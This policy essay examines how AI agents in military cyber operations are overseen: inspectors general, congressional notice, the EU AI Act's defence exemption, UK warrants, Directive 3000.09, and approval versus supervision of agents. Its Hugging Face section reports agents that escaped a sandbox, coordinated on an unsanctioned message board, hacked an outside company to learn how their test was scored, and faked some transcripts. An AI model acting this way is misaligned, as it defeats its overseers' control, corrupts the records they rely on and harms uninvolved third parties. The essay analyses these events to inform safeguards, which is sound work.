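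Inspectors general can examine both the supplier and the operation. The Defense Department's inspector general can read classified files and demand documents from contractors, and the NSA has its own inspector general. An embedded engineer who thinks a use is unlawful can report it to either office, even if the company's lawyers lack the clearance to discuss it. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must be told within 30 days.

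The independence of inspectors general depends partly on whether a president can easily remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the legally required notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Congress can also question the companies directly, and may soon do so more often. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the law firm Covington expects the House Armed Services Committee to investigate defence contractors much more from January 2027.

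An executive order that President Trump issued on 20 November made congressional inquiries into federal contractors harder. Contractors must now tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that refuses could lose its contracts. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) described the order as tightening control before the expected investigations. The administration's legal argument is that a president needs confidential advice, and a Justice Department opinion from August had already extended this claim to private advisers (Gibson Dunn, *DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege*).

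Suppose a congressional committee asked Anthropic whether its engineers had helped the NSA with an operation in Iran. The company would have to notify the White House, which might tell it to withhold some messages. If the committee then issued a subpoena, Anthropic would risk punishment by Congress for refusing and the loss of federal business for complying. A court might eventually settle the dispute, but probably only long after the operation had ended.

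### What the EU AI Act excludes

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a private company or a ministry. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so each country's government, parliament and courts remain responsible for overseeing its army's cyber operations.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same security agent to banks and armies, the product must still meet the Act's requirements, though military use of it remains exempt. If an army later lends its agent to the police, the police's use may also fall under the Act.

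The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. NATO's use of an OpenAI model doesn't exempt the company from these duties if the model is also on the European market. A model built for one defence ministry and never offered to anyone else would probably be outside the Act.

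The Act can therefore make a model safer before an army receives it, but it gives the Commission no authority over which networks the army enters. Incident reports may also miss military accidents. If an AI agent on a classified network damaged a hospital's computers by mistake, the model's developer might never learn enough to report it.

### Who oversees Britain's National Cyber Force

Britain carries out offensive cyber operations through the National Cyber Force, which it set up in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the armed forces, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the defence ministry's research laboratory. The Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary share responsibility for it. This joint structure avoids some of the split between military and intelligence organisations that exists in the United States, though the force still uses different legal powers for different operations.

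For some intrusions, a minister must sign a warrant and a senior judge must approve it before the team acts, except in urgent cases. For others, mainly overseas, a minister's authorisation is enough, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner later reviews how the power was used. Operations in an armed conflict may instead rely on the government's general power to use the armed forces.

If the British army owned the depots, the commissioner's office could ask how the team had kept the agent from wiping the wrong server. The office has a panel of technical advisers to help with such questions. But no rule specifically requires a warrant to name the model or its supplier.

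Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses who can see secret material. It mostly examines past operations, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports. Britain has no equivalent of the American duty to notify legislators within 48 hours, so an American committee is more likely to hear about a particular operation within days. However, a British judge may stop an intrusion before it starts.

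### Which gaps secrecy explains

None of these arrangements requires any one overseer to examine both a model and the operations that use it. For example, the NSA's testers might know that a model often confuses two types of server, and the defence committees might know that an agent built on it had just wiped one of those servers, but no public rule requires anyone to connect the two facts.

The American notice rules also apply to each operation separately. If AI agents let Cyber Command carry out 40 small operations a week, each with a 1% chance of provoking retaliation, the department might reasonably rate every one as low risk, so none would require notice within 48 hours. Over a quarter, the command would carry out 520 operations and could expect about five cases of retaliation. A two-hour quarterly briefing would give the committees about 14 seconds for each operation.

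Some operations do not require these notices because of who carries them out. The private companies that may attack criminal groups under the August 2026 memorandum are not armed forces, so section 395 would not cover their work even if it caused a diplomatic crisis.

Outsiders often can't judge whether an operation was wise until years later, and sometimes they never can. Part of this is unavoidable because operations need secrecy. If the public knew about a plan to wipe an intruder's server, the intruder could move the passwords stored there first. Naming the model afterwards might help a foreign service look for its weaknesses or for the engineers who support it. Even a secret report carries more risk when more people read it.

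But secrecy doesn't explain why classified notices to the defence committees can leave out the AI. The committees may already learn the target, which is usually more sensitive than the supplier's name. Identifying the model and stating whether the company's staff took part would add little risk. The government could also publish the rules of its testing framework without publishing the tests, and give yearly totals of sensitive operations without naming any.

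Outsiders would still have to trust someone else's judgement of each operation's risks. A department that wants to go ahead may rate the chance of retaliation as low, and only someone who has seen the plan can challenge that rating. In practice, that means a few legislators and their cleared staff, who need enough technical knowledge to ask what the AI agent could have done wrong.

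## Human control of agents in cyber operations

How closely a person controls an AI agent largely determines how much it can do wrong before anyone notices. Under approval, often called "human in the loop", the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. A commander can also set limits in advance on what the agent may do, where and for how long, and leave it to work alone. One operation can combine all three kinds of control.

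### Three minutes at 2 a.m.

Suppose an intruder's program on one depot's server starts copying itself to the other depots at 2 a.m., one every ten seconds. The army's agent detects this after five seconds and could disconnect the server within another second. The analyst on duty needs three minutes to read the alert and decide whether to disconnect the server.

On another night, an agent has valid orders to wipe a server abroad that the intruder has rented. It gets into the server at 2:00:00. By 2:00:20 it has found a second machine with a copy of the stolen passwords, and it could wipe both machines in ten seconds. But the second machine is a clinic's, hijacked by the intruder, and the operator would again need three minutes to work this out.

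| Control | On the army's own network | In the foreign network |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The analyst agrees at 2:03:05, when the program has already reached 18 more depots | The operator refuses to wipe the clinic's machine, but the intruder has three more minutes to notice the agent |
| Supervision | The agent disconnects the server at 2:00:06; after a false alarm, the analyst would reconnect it | The agent wipes both machines by 2:00:30, and the order to stop comes almost three minutes too late |
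| Limits set in advance | The agent disconnects the server at 2:00:06, if its limits allow this | The agent wipes only the address in its orders and leaves the clinic alone |

The agent is equally fast in both cases, but the army can easily undo a mistake only on its own network. A depot that loses its connection for three minutes loses very little. The clinic may have no backup, and the army can't restore one for it. Supervision therefore works well for reversible actions but badly for destructive ones that take seconds.

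Limits set in advance can fail if the information behind them is wrong or out of date. If the hosting company reassigns the intruder's address to another customer after the planners write the orders, the agent will wipe that customer's machine while staying within its limits.

Approval also fails, for a different reason, when an agent takes many small steps. If an operator takes ten seconds to approve each of 500 commands, the whole operation requires 83 minutes of approvals, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. For the foreign network, it would be better to let the agent explore within fixed limits and require approval before it changes or deletes anything.

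### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

An agent on the army's own network mainly has to follow the army's internal rules. An operation in a foreign network needs orders from an official authorized to give them, and the law of armed conflict applies if there is an armed conflict. The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers neither case.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is autonomous, but the operator can intervene before it does unacceptable damage.

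The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its definitions do not cover either agent. By analogy, however, the supervised agent that chose to wipe the clinic's machine would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The agent that could act on only one address would be semi-autonomous, because a person had picked the target.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* has excluded cyberspace systems since it was first issued in 2012. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the Pentagon was permitting less human control over systems that deploy malware and exploits, and linked this to the Pentagon's wish for agile responses to computer threats. That reason fits the defence of a network under attack much better than it fits a planned operation abroad, but the exclusion covers both.

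As a result, several of the directive's requirements do not apply to cyber tools. Developers must test the weapons it does cover under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Each weapon must finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require a new review.

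Even for the weapons it covers, the directive requires only designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is less than many people think it requires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy. The directive also exempts some systems from senior review, including those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An agent that wipes servers might qualify for this exemption, so deleting the cyber exclusion would not necessarily require the three officials to review it.

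A contractual promise to follow Directive 3000.09 therefore adds no human control over cyber operations. If the department extended the directive to cyberspace, its staff would have to follow the new version, but OpenAI's contract cites a dated version and might still refer to the old one. A company that wants a person to approve destructive actions in foreign networks has to write that requirement into the contract.

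The directive's definitions also came up in the department's dispute with Anthropic. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the definitions updated and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap. That disagreement matters less for cyber work, because the exclusion covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous tools.

The text may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised version appears to be public.

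NSPM-11 covers AI across the national security agencies, with no exception for cyberspace. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Supervision would meet that definition even in the clinic case, where the correction came too late. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that saw an agent going wrong could therefore warn the operators, but could not shut the agent down on its own authority.

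In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that systems would have to allow human supervision and termination, and keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. The department would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. If the final law copies the directive's exclusion, it will still not cover agents in foreign networks.

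Some allies use broader language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principles for AI in defence, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain's defence ministry uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases apply to military AI in general, not only weapons, so they can more easily cover a cyber agent. But they don't specify whether a person must approve an action such as wiping a system or only monitor it.

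### What a commander has to foresee

During an armed conflict, commanders have legal duties whether or not a Pentagon directive applies. They may attack only military targets, must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A bad outcome alone therefore doesn't prove a violation, but a commander can't defend an attack by saying that nobody considered its effects.

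Suppose an army at war wants to disable the computers that direct an enemy's air defences. A careful commander would ask what else those computers do, whether they share a power supply or network with a hospital, and whether the damage could spread. With ordinary malware, engineers can read the code and test it on copies of the target's machines. An AI agent chooses its route only after it gets in. It may encounter a machine that wasn't in any test, and like any generative model, it may choose differently when run again.

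Participants in a workshop that the Lieber Institute reported on noted that malware that uses a generative model to rewrite its own code is even harder to predict. They warned that a commander acting in good faith may be unable to learn enough to judge whether relying on such a tool is reasonable, partly because the available ways to test it are limited.

If an agent stays within its orders in all 200 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 operations would be about 78%. The calculation assumes that the enemy's network resembles the test network, which nobody can fully check beforehand.

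When events move quickly, fewer precautions are feasible, so relying on a model's output without checking it may sometimes be lawful. Some participants worried that people would skip the check out of habit, even when they had time for it. Speed seems a much better excuse when the enemy sets the pace, as in the attack on the depots, than when a commander has spent weeks planning an operation and chosen when to start it.

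The law is also unsettled on what counts as civilian harm in cyberspace. If data is an "object", a city's pension records have the same protection from attack as its pension office. If it isn't, an agent that deletes the records but leaves the computers intact may not have broken the main targeting rules. Some experts would protect only "essential" data, but an agent would then have to recognise which files are essential, and the experts disagree on that. A cautious commander could order the agent to treat all civilian data as protected.

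### Checking Cyber Command's promise

Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Novotny also said that existing military rules, rather than new AI rules, govern the risk to civilian systems, and that the command tests whether a model does "what we say".

Novotny's promise only rules out leaving an agent entirely alone. Either supervision or approval would satisfy it, and the command was testing several levels of oversight at the time. The promise was also a remark in an interview, so it doesn't bind Novotny's successor.

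Checking a promise of human control would take a written rule listing which actions need a person's approval, such as deleting data or moving to a machine the orders don't cover. It would also take logs of each request, what the operator could see, how long the operator took to decide and how often the operator refused. If operators approved 300 destructive actions in a median of two seconds, their approval was a formality. For supervised agents, the command would need to stop them in unannounced drills and measure what they had done by the time they stopped.

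Someone outside the command would then have to read the results. An inspector general or the cleared staff of a congressional committee could do this without making any operation public. But the department's record on the autonomous weapons directive isn't encouraging. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

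Some Army researchers are less confident than Novotny was. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, describes a "control deficit" in which agents are changing cyber operations faster than people are developing ways to use them responsibly. The causes it lists include technical weaknesses, poor trust between operators and agents, and insufficient governance. Too much trust can be as harmful as too little, since an operator who trusts an agent completely will approve everything it proposes.

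### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best public evidence about how agents can escape control comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI agents being evaluated for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tried to contain the agents in a sandbox and never intended them to attack another company. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the models included a prototype meant only for internal use, and they exploited numerous zero-day vulnerabilities.

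Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's summary of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

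The investigators had unusual access, and METR took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research noted that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

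The agents had a narrow task and pursued it by breaking into a company that had no part in the test, so a clear goal does not keep an agent within its owner's intentions. In an authorised operation, an army's agent that had to find stolen passwords could similarly break into a telephone company's network because that seemed the quickest way.

Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so planners cannot rely on one agent's mistake standing out against the behaviour of the others. Here, hundreds of agents worked together on the same mistake, and an operator who watched one agent at a time could have missed the common plan.

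Supervision also depends on records that people can trust. According to Noze's summary, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were faked. If an agent can alter the record of its own actions, neither a supervisor nor an inspector general can rely on it, so the logs have to come from a separate system that the agent can't access.

The incident does not provide a failure rate for military agents. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board, but those agents had already ignored their isolation, so the figure is little help in estimating how often agents in general break out. A military team would probably run far fewer agents, watch them more closely and give them a different kind of task. There is no public evidence that an American military agent has escaped control in a foreign network.

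Other differences make authorised operations riskier. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, so the breakout was a sign that something had gone wrong. A military agent starts on a live network with permission to break in, so an unauthorised intrusion may be mistaken for an authorised one. OpenAI could also explain its accident to Hugging Face and help with the repair. If an American agent disabled a hospital's computers in another country, that country's government might not believe it was an accident, and the United States might not want to admit that it had an agent there.

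### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposals

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had warned about such failures before July in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee et al., 2026). The paper examined AI systems that could conduct whole cyber campaigns by themselves, with the skill of advanced criminal groups or even intelligence agencies. Operators could lose control of such agents because the agents pursue the wrong aims, an adversary takes them over, or several agents fail together.

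In August, *AI-Cyber Operations*, by a colleague at the institute, proposed eight safeguards for the new programme in which private companies may attack foreign criminal groups under government control. Most of the safeguards would suit Cyber Command equally well.

Before an operation, developers would test the agent in a secure and realistic cyber range. Senior officials would certify that it works well enough, and political leaders would separately certify that its use is appropriate. Congressional committees would receive each decision and the reasons for it, including refusals. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber agents from its senior review, and this process would give them something similar. Congress would also learn about an agent before its first operation. As with the legal reviews of cyber weapons, someone would have to decide when a change of model requires a new certificate.

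During the operation, people would monitor the agent in real time and be able to restrict it or shut it down. Shutdown is difficult in a foreign network because the agent may lose contact with its operators when they want to stop it. Designers could make the agent stop automatically whenever the connection fails. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a control system could leave the system in a worse state than if the agent had finished, so tests on a cyber range should cover interruptions as well as completed attacks.

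Tamper-proof logs would let investigators reconstruct what happened. Congress would receive a report whenever an agent exceeded its limits, and as much of this as possible would be made public. Existing notices to the defence committees depend mostly on the type of operation and its expected risks, while this report would depend on what the agent did. The institute also wants stiffer penalties for negligent companies, and wants targets chosen only where the benefit clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk of losing control.

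### Speed against rivals

Critics of such limits can point out that other countries may not adopt them. The institute's researchers wrote in Just Security that the Chinese operation of 2025 automated 80% to 90% of its work with Claude Code, and that states have powerful incentives to go further. Retired Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, who led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, told an April conference that American forces must "constantly be sparring" as far from home as they can, according to Axios. A force that waits for certificates and approvals while its rivals' agents keep working may lose access to networks it needs.

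The institute accepts that rivals will not wait, but argues that safeguards should match the agents' abilities and the operators' means of controlling them. Officials could then relax the safeguards as control improves. The institute also argues that the United States needs legitimacy to sustain such operations, and that a serious accident could destroy that legitimacy.

The safeguards also cause very different amounts of delay. Testing and certification may delay an agent's first use by weeks, but they do not slow later operations. Logging hardly slows an agent at all. Approval takes time, but even GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over the British test network, and three 20-minute pauses before the most destructive steps would have added about 6% to that.

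Speed matters most when an army defends its own network, where it can safely let an agent act first and correct it later. The decision is harder when the army can stop an ongoing attack only by disabling a server abroad. A commander could prepare by approving action against specific servers in advance, for a few hours at a time, after someone has checked who else uses them. But if the army discovered the server only during the attack, the commander would have to choose between accepting more damage at home and disabling the server before anyone had time to study the effects.
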